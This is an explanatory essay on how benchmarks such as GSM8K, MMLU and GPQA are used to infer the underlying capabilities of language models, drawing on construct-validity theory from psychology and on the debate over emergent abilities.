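# Measuring the underlying capabilities of foundation models with benchmarks

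## From task accuracy to underlying capabilities

A foundation model is a machine learning model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini are familiar examples. The Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) and conceded there that nobody yet clearly understood what these models could do.

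Evaluators mostly use benchmarks to find out what foundation models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each question or task is an item, and the usual score is task accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly. But people usually want to know about a broader latent capability, such as mathematical reasoning, which evaluators can't observe directly and have to infer from the model's answers.

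### Testing on data from the same source

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces machine learning's standard test to DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much early AI work. Researchers repeatedly failed to deliver what they had promised. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. DARPA needed a way to measure progress, and in the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework. An organiser picks one narrow problem, publishes a training set for building models, and holds back a test set from the same source. Every model is then scored on the test set. In the classic example, MNIST, models identify handwritten digits in small images, and current methods are right about 99.87% of the time.

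The statistics behind that figure are simple. For a model $f$ and a test set $D_e$ of items $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the empirical error is

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where, for plain right-or-wrong marking, $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Accuracy is one minus this. The quantity of interest is the expected error $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average over everything the source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together let the first stand in for the second: the test data are independent of the model (so nobody trained on them), the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. With 1,000 items and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points.

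For a single-purpose system, test accuracy is nearly all anyone needs. For example, a sorting office might want a machine to read digits on envelopes. If the envelopes look like the test images, test accuracy is the share of digits the machine will read correctly, and the office doesn't need a theory of digit-reading ability. But this guarantee only covers images from the same source as the test set. ImageNet is a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when other researchers rebuilt its test set by copying the original collection procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, though their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had gathered the pictures.

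Language models can also be tested on text from the same source as their training data. They are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of mostly internet text, so developers can hold back some of that text and measure how well the model predicts it. This measure improves smoothly as models grow, but hardly anyone wants a model for continuing random web pages. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how researchers shifted their attention from prediction on held-out text to capabilities after finding that one model trained this way could also summarise, translate and answer questions.

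People ask the same foundation model for help with tasks as different as tax returns and proofs, and they will later ask for things no one has listed. These uses don't come from a single distribution, so the condition that test items be independent draws from that distribution can't be applied. Accuracy on a benchmark is still a decent estimate of accuracy on similar items, but any broader claim needs further justification.

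### GSM8K taken apart

GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems, illustrates the step from accuracy on a task to a wider claim about capability. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) splits the set into 7,500 training and 1,000 test problems. Contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem went into the set if the two answers agreed. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total (72).

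Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and described each by its phenomenon, its task and its metric. For GSM8K:

- The phenomenon, the abstract thing of interest, is multi-step mathematical reasoning.
- The task is to answer grade-school word problems with a short free response.
- The metric is exact match between the model's final answer and the reference answer.

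A GSM8K score is calculated from only the task and the metric. A score of 80% means that the model produced the right final number on about 800 of 1,000 problems and, if the statistical conditions hold, that it would do about as well on more problems from the same writers. The claim that the model "can reason mathematically" comes from how the dataset is described. Cobbe and colleagues offered it as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability", and a year later *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models on many benchmarks, listed it as a "mathematical reasoning scenario". Anyone who puts a score in a table under that label has already inferred mathematical reasoning from it, without having to argue for the inference.

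Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when its scores are also taken to measure logical reasoning. That seems fair, since the problems need nothing beyond early algebra and Cobbe and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to reading the question properly. Arithmetic poses a less obvious problem. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator because calculation mistakes were common, whereas *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* had models do the arithmetic themselves. So although the items and the marking rule were the same, the two percentages reflect somewhat different mixtures of skill.

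Benchmarks commonly collect and mark answers in three ways. In multiple choice, the model picks from a short list, so random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. In exact match, a program gives credit only if the model's answer is identical to the one in the answer key. In grading by a model, a second language model judges whether the response is correct. Many benchmarks use more than one of these methods. Bean and colleagues found exact match in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, multiple choice in 40.0%, and grading by a model in 17.1%.

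### Correct marks, misleading score

Even when the answer key has no errors and the marking is perfect, accuracy can overstate or understate an ability. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning, and a metric that looks only at the final answer overstates ability by counting them as successes.

Task accuracy can also understate a model's capabilities. MMLU (Massive Multi-task Language Understanding) is a benchmark of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small language model, reset its final layers at random 80 times, and retrained each copy on the same mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies fell into two groups. One group scored at least 25%, the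 score expected from guessing, and the other scored close to zero. Ignorance of history or law can't explain scores so far below chance, which occurred because those copies had failed to learn the multiple-choice format.

The best-known case is the dispute over "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones, and gave dozens of examples. GPT-3 models' scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

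In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a deflationary explanation. Suppose an answer consists of $L$ tokens, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the metric gives credit only if all of them are right. Then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}.$$

The same arithmetic holds for a solution that needs $L$ correct steps. With 20 steps it gives:

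| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on the whole answer | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 81.8% | 0.2 |

Going from 0.90 to 0.99 per step looks like steady improvement in the last column and like a breakthrough in the middle one. (The formula treats steps as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say outright that this is false of real models, and use it as an approximation.)

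They then tested this explanation with GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models got larger, performance jumped when measured by whole-answer accuracy but rose smoothly when measured by the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs. Some models also scored zero because the tests were short, and 100 questions cannot distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from no ability. With more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Across BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities had appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

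Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that scoring long answers by exact match may disguise gradual gains. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that a multiple-choice score is also a step function, changing from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable one. When they rescored one model family, LaMDA, with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves, its jumps on those tasks disappeared.

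Partial credit can make a badly wrong answer look nearly right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Which metric to use depends on the claim. Whole-answer accuracy suits claims about whether a model gets sums right, and digit-level accuracy suits claims about whether a bigger model is making progress.

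The strong version of the mirage thesis has not held up in later work. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a turning point on MMLU at a certain level of training loss, which remains under continuous metrics. Zhao and colleagues' two clusters also remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous loss. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the correct token stayed tiny for a long time, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a point that varied from run to run. When they copied attention patterns (which record what earlier text the model draws on) from the later checkpoint into the earlier one,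 most of the jump appeared early, so something inside the model had changed. The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the tasks were very simple. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. An accuracy curve alone cannot show which cases those are.

### Who needs capability claims

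Developers need to know a model's underlying capabilities to decide what to build next and what to worry about. A near-zero score may mean that a model is far from having an ability or only one modest improvement away, and the difference matters a good deal if the ability is dangerous. Users need to know these capabilities because benchmarks almost never include their own tasks. Kearns gives the example of mathematics, where people do not much care how a system does on any particular benchmark but want to know whether it can do mathematics, since that bears on whether it can file their taxes or teach their children.

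European law also relies on them. The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, a model falls in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* adds that such benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risks. The Act therefore assumes that capabilities can be inferred from benchmark results, as GSM8K's label does. It also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

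In practice, the Act relies heavily on training compute as a proxy for capability. It presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass this threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, suggest measuring capability more directly by combining scores from benchmarks in knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one weighted number and comparing it with that of a reference model. They would revise the whole procedure every six months. They leave open whether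 their method is suitable for the legal classification. The question has become more practical because the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent out its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The chain from construct to claim

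Freiesleben and Zezulka break the reasoning from score to claim into separate inferences, each with its own conditions. Generalization extends a result from the test items to other items of the same kind. Extrapolation extends it to other benchmarks, and needs evidence that performance holds up across them. Conceptualization extends it to the task in the abstract, and needs an argument that the items and the metric represent that task. A claim about a latent capability also needs a theory of what the capability is, and items that the theory connects to it. Following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, they compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failed inference can undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound.

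The score has a history of its own before any of this starts. From beginning to end, with GSM8K as the example, the chain runs as follows:

1. Someone names the construct, the theoretical quantity that the test is meant to measure: multi-step mathematical reasoning.
2. Writers turn it into items, and the benchmark's makers decide which to keep: word problems with two to eight steps.
3. Writers supply an answer key, and other people check it: 72 clips.
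4. Evaluators put the items to a model under particular conditions, with or without a calculator, and mark what comes back.
5. A formula turns the marks into a number, either the plain share of correct answers or an estimate of ability that takes the difficulty of the items into account.
6. Somebody reads the number as a claim, which may be as narrow as "solves most problems like these" or as wide as "can be trusted with a tax return". The degree to which the number supports the claim is its construct validity.

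## What it means to say that a model can reason

Two people can agree that a model answered 90% of the questions on a reasoning benchmark correctly and still disagree about whether it can reason, because they mean different things by "reasoning". One thinks a model reasons if it solves certain kinds of problem, such as syllogisms, number sequences and planning puzzles. The other counts only answers that the model worked out rather than memorised. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to say at least what a term excludes when it has no agreed definition, and give the example that "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning".

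Psychologists faced the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, and since the 1950s they have developed three main accounts of what makes a test of such things valid. Freiesleben (2026) compares how the three apply to language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* and argues for the oldest.

### Reasoning as a place in a network

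An employer who uses a block-moving test to hire workers can check later whether the high scorers do the job well. Nobody can check an anxiety test this way, because there is no separate record of how anxious people are. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws connect it to other constructs, and at least some laws in the system must involve things people can observe. They called this system of laws a nomological network ("nomological" means lawlike).

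In Cronbach and Meehl's example, students' scores on a test correlate .50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Cronbach and Meehl reject the ambition interpretation because a test of ambition should have correlated with social class and career aims too.

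A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if those correlations are stronger than its correlations with measures of different constructs. On the network account, "this model reasons" means that the model does well on tests whose scores fit reasoning's place in the network. One benchmark can't establish this, because the pattern of correlations only appears across several tests and many models.

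When a prediction from the network fails, Cronbach and Meehl see three possible explanations: the test doesn't measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the study was flawed. Researchers may change the test or the network, but they then need fresh data, because the revised theory may only fit the quirks of one sample. They also need to agree on the network. If one person takes aggressiveness to mean open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. The two people who disagree about memorised answers have the same problem.

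### Reasoning as the end of an argument

*Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. On this account, people validate a particular interpretation of a score, and a single score, such as a model's score on GSM8K, can support some interpretations better than others. Messick also held that validity is a matter of degree and changes with new findings.

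Michael Kane, the theorist who compared inferences to the spans of a bridge, refined this into a method of argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt it to benchmarks in four steps, which would apply to reasoning roughly as follows:

1. State the intended conclusion exactly. "This model reasons" might become "this model draws correct conclusions from new premises, in English, in up to five steps".
2. List the conditions under which the score would support that conclusion. For example, the premises must really be new to the model, and the items must cover the kinds of inference in the claim.
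3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again.

Under Kane's approach, decisions based on scores have to meet further conditions. If a company wants to give its tax work to whichever model scores highest on reasoning, that rule has to serve its purpose, be fair to different groups of people, and avoid bad side effects.

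### Reasoning as a cause of the scores

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury.

On this causal account, a benchmark measures reasoning only if reasoning is a real attribute of models and differences in it cause the differences in their scores. Suppose some models score higher because they saw the items in training. If those models also happen to reason better, the scores will correlate with reasoning, but reasoning won't have caused the differences. The correlation therefore doesn't support the claim that the benchmark measures reasoning on the causal account, though it might on a network analysis.

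### Which account suits language models

Freiesleben's main objection to the causal account is that it assumes too much exists. Human reasoning plausibly depends on known kinds of biological and cognitive mechanisms. But he finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He thinks anyone who says that models possess it bears the burden of proof.

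Defenders can appeal to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained models. If researchers can find the parts that produce a behaviour, and changing those parts changes the behaviour, then something real is causing it. Freiesleben accepts this as partial support, but he points out that most results concern narrow things, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. He wants equally solid results for abilities as complex as reasoning. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues copied between checkpoints were just as narrow. More research could close this gap in the evidence, though.

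Another reply comes from Borsboom's own work. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, he, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that an ability can cause differences between people's scores without the same causal account holding within any one person. Similarly, differences in reasoning could explain why one model outscores another even if no model contains a separable reasoning part. But "this model reasons" is a claim about a single model, and they say that to support a causal claim at that level, researchers have to represent the processes inside the individual.

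Freiesleben also considers and rejects two realist positions. A strict realist could say that if models have no such attribute, people should stop ascribing capabilities to them. He finds this too restrictive, since capability words help people describe and predict what models do. A more relaxed realist could identify a capability with the behaviour itself. But doing well on questions about other people's beliefs doesn't cause a model to do well on reasoning questions, so this position leaves only a set of correlations, which is much the same as the network account.

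Freiesleben has two complaints about the argument account. The first is that it covers so much, including the ethics of how people use scores, that it becomes hard to say where validity is established. Freiesleben and Zezulka answer that a bad use of a score needn't undermine its interpretation, so evaluators can assess the two separately. Freiesleben's more serious complaint is that the account helps people justify conclusions about reasoning without helping them work out what reasoning is. Kane's defenders can reply that Kane already asks for a network when the construct is theoretical, as Freiesleben acknowledges. Evaluators can then use the argument account to see that they need a theory and the network account to build one.

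Networks are useful in practice because they give "reasoning" a definite meaning without requiring anyone to show that it exists inside the model. Evaluators can also use a network to decide which tests to build and which correlations to expect. Borsboom objected that psychologists can define few if any of their terms this way. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to get the same people to take enough tests, whereas evaluators can easily run another benchmark on the same models.

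He also concedes that a good fit between scores and network wouldn't prove that reasoning causes the scores. But if reasoning does cause them, the predicted correlations should appear, so checking for them is worthwhile either way. He thinks a good fit would partly justify describing models in human terms even if reasoning isn't the cause. That seems right for someone who only wants to predict how a model will do on similar tasks. It is less reassuring to anyone who worries about memorised answers, because a correlation between two benchmarks could come from reasoning or from leaks that affected both. Networks look like the best place to start, but the claim that reasoning causes the scores still needs causal evidence.

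### Borrowing a theory of human abilities

Anyone who wants a network for reasoning has to get it from somewhere. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which many researchers regard as the best supported one available. It has three levels:

- Narrow tasks, at the bottom. Those for reasoning include continuing a sequence (induction), solving syllogisms (deduction) and multistep search problems (planning).
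- Broad capabilities, in the middle. Reasoning is one, alongside working memory, processing speed, visual processing and long-term retrieval.
- A general factor called *g*, at the top, which accounts for the tendency of people who are good at one capability to be good at others. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real thing or a convenient summary.

A capability score is a weighted average of task scores. If model $m$ scores $T_{mj}$ on the benchmark for task $j$, its reasoning score is

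$$R_m=\sum_j w_jT_{mj},$$

where the weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and reflect how much each task contributes to reasoning. Before averaging, evaluators should check each task benchmark on its own. Do the items represent the task? Do two separately built sequence benchmarks agree? Then they compare the reasoning scores of many models with their scores on other capabilities. Freiesleben expects a positive correlation with working memory and none with emotional intelligence.

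The theory helps evaluators avoid construct underrepresentation, which occurs when a test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. A benchmark made up entirely of syllogisms has this problem if its makers call it a reasoning test. The theory also keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to the everyday one. People who hear that a model "can reason" will assume roughly what they would assume about a person, including that it has related abilities, so a definition far from everyday usage would mislead them.

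But the theory's correlations come from testing people, and they may not hold for models. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some language models do extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, a combination the theory doesn't predict. Tests designed for people also rely on assumptions that may not hold for models. Models may have seen the questions in training, which is one reason Freiesleben and Zezulka advise against simply giving them these tests. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success on its problems wouldn't show that a model could solve the same problems with awkward numbers.

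If model scores don't fit the human pattern, either the benchmarks are poor or models' abilities are organised differently. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible, but evaluators who keep repairing benchmarks until the results look human will never discover that models are different. Cronbach and Meehl demand fresh data after every repair, which offers some protection. The theory seems safe to borrow as a list of what reasoning includes. Its correlations are better treated as hypotheses, because a model that reasons well may still be unable to keep track of a long set of instructions.

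### Succeeding when it tries

Philosophers also ask what it means to have a capability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One right answer could be luck, so he has to succeed reliably to count as having the ability. Poor conditions can hide an ability, so mistakes in a badly lit room don't prove that he lacks it. He could also have a perfect record without the ability, if he had memorised those particular vases, or if he was picking out the most worn ones and the forgeries happened to be in the worst condition.

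A simple definition is that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions, such as a certain prompt. This accounts for lucky successes and for failures caused by poor conditions, but not for memorisation. Harding and Sharadin adapt the old philosophical idea that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. In their version, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across questions whenever it is "trying" to do X. They use "trying" to mean that aiming at X is the best explanation of the model's output, without assuming that models have intentions.

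They also suggest a test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when an evaluator changes 23 to 24, and stay the same when the evaluator asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer to 23 + 34 is still correct, but it doesn't count as an attempt to add because it won't change with the numbers.

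Evaluators would then discard the outputs that weren't attempts and calculate the success rate among the rest. If a model refuses 60 out of 100 addition questions and gets 38 of the other 40 right, its task accuracy is 38%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain safety training, which in their view mostly makes a model less likely to try to produce outputs such as hate speech and leaves the underlying ability in place. They also warn that a success rate based on few attempts is weak evidence.

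The analysis runs into several difficulties:

- Safety training might one day work so well that no prompt could get a model to try. It could still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin could add that the model must have some action available that would lead to X, where "available" means that the model has a reasonable probability of producing it.
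- Some tasks leave no room for harmless changes. In translation, any change to the input may call for a different output. It is also unclear how much rewording turns a memorised question into a new one.
- Two abilities may produce the same outputs in every condition. Harding and Sharadin give the example of understanding language and merely being sensitive to which words occur together. To tell these apart, researchers may have to look inside the model, where the causal account also leads.

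Reasoning is harder to handle this way than addition because everyone knows which changes matter to a sum, while people need to know what reasoning is before they can say which changes matter to it. Harding and Sharadin assume that evaluators have already chosen a suitable way of testing the ability, so their analysis can't replace an account of construct validity. They would also accept that Kevin can detect forgeries if he uses a rule of thumb that works on every vase. By the same standard, a model with a shortcut that worked on every syllogism would be able to solve syllogisms, but people could still disagree about whether it was reasoning.

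### What benchmark papers report

Benchmark makers often skip these questions, judging by Bean and colleagues' review. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks left 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to narrow these to 522, from which 29 experts selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark of language model capabilities. On a sample of 50 papers, the automatic screening scored 84% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped papers, so it may have dropped some relevant ones.

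The reviewers often disagreed. Two of them independently read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement was .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (the Brennan–Prediger kappa). On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages below are therefore approximate, especially where they depend on judgement.

| Finding | Share |
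|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% of benchmarks |
| Definition is contested | 47.8% of those definitions |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of benchmarks |
| Compares itself with benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% of benchmarks |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% of benchmarks |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of benchmarks |

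Together, the top two rows imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks have a stated and widely agreed definition. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that only argue that their tasks are realistic. Cronbach and Meehl would want comparisons with tests of similar things and of different things, but only about a third of the papers make even the comparison with similar tests. Reasoning is one of the most popular subjects, with 18.5% of the benchmarks.

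Psychologists don't do much better. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few of them use networks to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. The benchmark review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends in 2024, so practice may have improved since.

### Evidence for and against a reasoning test

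Imagine a new benchmark of 300 items, split equally between number sequences, syllogisms and planning puzzles. Its makers call it a reasoning test, define reasoning as drawing correct conclusions from unfamiliar information, and run it on 60 models. They could then look for evidence like this:

| What they check | Supports "reasoning" | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with reasoning tests by other people, in other formats | Strong | Weak |
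| Correlation with quizzes on facts | Clearly weaker | Just as strong |
| Changing a premise that matters | Models switch to the new right answer | Models repeat the old answer |
| Changing names or wording | Answers stay the same | Answers change |
| Training a model on similar items | It improves on other reasoning tests too | It improves only on this test |
| Reading the wrong answers | Mostly faulty inferences | Mostly misread instructions or wrong formats |

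The other tests should use different formats, since two multiple-choice tests may agree only because both reward skill at multiple choice. The check on training comes from Cronbach and Meehl's remarks about coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. This check and the changes to premises and wording are also small experiments, so they provide some of the causal evidence that correlations can't.

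Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough limits on a test's validity. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a test's makers define reasoning as independent of factual knowledge, and their test correlates .70 with a facts quiz. Then at least 49% of the reliable variation in scores (the part that isn't random error) is unrelated to reasoning, and at most 51% can reflect it. If the test also correlates .80 with another reasoning test, the 64% of variation they share can't all reflect reasoning, because that would exceed the 51% limit. The other test must also depend on factual knowledge, so part of the .80 correlation comes from knowledge that raises scores on both tests.

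The makers could respond by changing their definition. Under the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, broad capabilities should correlate, so some correlation with knowledge would not be a problem. But they would need to say how much correlation they expect before looking at new data.

Real results would probably be mixed. Scores might correlate well with those on other reasoning tests and change little when evaluators reword the items, while training on similar items improves scores on this test and no others. The makers could then fairly claim that high-scoring models solve new sequences, syllogisms and planning puzzles of the kinds they tested, but they should take "reasoning" out of the benchmark's name until they find out why the training doesn't improve scores on other reasoning tests.

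## GPQA: questions that experts can answer and web searchers cannot

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein, Hou and colleagues introduced it in *GPQA* (2023), where they checked that specialists could answer the questions and that capable people from other fields mostly couldn't, even with the whole web to search. AI companies and evaluators often present GPQA as a reasoning test, but the researchers wanted it for a different purpose and never tried to show that the questions measure reasoning.

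### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

David Rein explained the motive for GPQA in a podcast interview reproduced in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. As models take on work that needs expertise their users lack, the users need a way to decide whether to trust the results. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes several proposed solutions. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a less knowledgeable judge, in the hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones.

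To test whether debate works, researchers need questions that the judges can't answer alone but whose answers the researchers know. Grade-school maths problems are too easy, and unsolved scientific problems have no known answers. One experimental design, called sandwiching, uses a model that does better than the unaided judges but worse than experts. Researchers compare the judges' verdicts with the experts' answers to see whether the model's help made the judges more accurate.

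Many earlier experiments created the gap in knowledge artificially, for instance by asking about a story that the judge wasn't allowed to read in full. Recchia and colleagues doubt that success in such experiments would carry over to harder, more realistic problems. GPQA was designed around a gap that comes from years of training in a subject.

### How Rein and colleagues made the questions

They hired 61 freelancers through the website Upwork, all of whom had a PhD or were working towards one. Each question went through five steps:

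1. A specialist wrote a hard question with four options and explained the right answer. The instructions asked for questions that other specialists in the field could answer, ideally without seeing the options, and that outsiders couldn't answer even with the internet.
2. A first expert in the same field answered it, then read the author's explanation and suggested improvements.
3. The author revised the question.
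4. A second expert answered the revised version.
5. Three non-experts tried it. These were people with the same level of training in a different field, such as a physicist facing a chemistry question. They could use any website except AI assistants, and had to spend at least 15 minutes.

The payments reinforced the instructions. Question writers earned a bonus for each expert who answered correctly and each non-expert who answered wrongly. They couldn't gain much by making a question vague, because experts would get it wrong too. Non-experts earned a bonus for right answers, which gave them a reason to keep searching.

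"Google-proof" here therefore means that skilled people from outside the field usually answer incorrectly, even with a financial incentive, plenty of time and a search engine. The label depends on the tools people had in 2023. A non-expert using one of today's models would get most of the questions right.

### The extended, main and Diamond sets

Rein and colleagues released the questions in three nested sets. The extended set has all of them, and the other two keep only questions on which the validators' answers met certain conditions:

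| Set | Questions | Of two experts | Of three non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | 546 | No condition | No condition |
| Main | 448 | At least one right | At most two right |
| Diamond | 198 | Both right | At most one right |

Most reported scores are for Diamond. Rein and colleagues included questions that both experts answered correctly, and also some that one expert had missed, provided that the expert recognised the mistake afterwards. The experts' recorded accuracy on Diamond is therefore about 81% and not 100%. Later descriptions, such as the one in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), usually say only that both experts had to be right.

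### What the gap between experts and non-experts shows

On the extended set, experts chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time. Non-experts did so 34% of the time, although they spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question. Random guessing would score 25%, so the non-experts did about as well as people who knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest.

An accuracy of 65% looks low for people tested in their own field. The paper attributes many of their errors to the difficulty of the questions, in a passage quoted in From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*. Excluding clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect raises the figure to 74%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes this adjustment as leaving out flawed questions, but it leaves out the experts' own mistakes. In the remaining quarter of cases, the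 question may have had no single defensible answer, or the expert may not have known that part of the field well enough.

The experts' success is evidence that the questions are objective, because an answer that specialists reach independently is probably more than the question writer's opinion. The non-experts' failure is evidence that the questions are difficult. Both results are needed, because experts would also pass easy questions and non-experts would also fail badly written ones. Most of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review have no human baseline.

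But none of this selects for questions that require reasoning. Outsiders can fail a question because it takes a long derivation, or because it depends on a fact that only people in the subfield would know to look for. Question writers earned the same bonus either way. A model might also recall an answer that outsiders couldn't find in half an hour, since models train on far more text than anyone could search in that time.

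Descriptions of the benchmark tend to leave this out. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for instance, describes GPQA's questions as "requiring deep reasoning rather than surface-level retrieval". An essay on From the New World objects that GPQA must be a test of narrow expertise, because its makers chose questions that clever generalists can't solve. The essay describes the selection fairly, but questions chosen this way could still require reasoning. The non-experts could look up individual facts and still failed, so some of the difficulty probably lies in knowing which facts matter and how to combine them. An organic chemist who commented on the essay discussed one question about counting possible products, and suspected that most chemists with PhDs would have to write out all the structures to get the right number.

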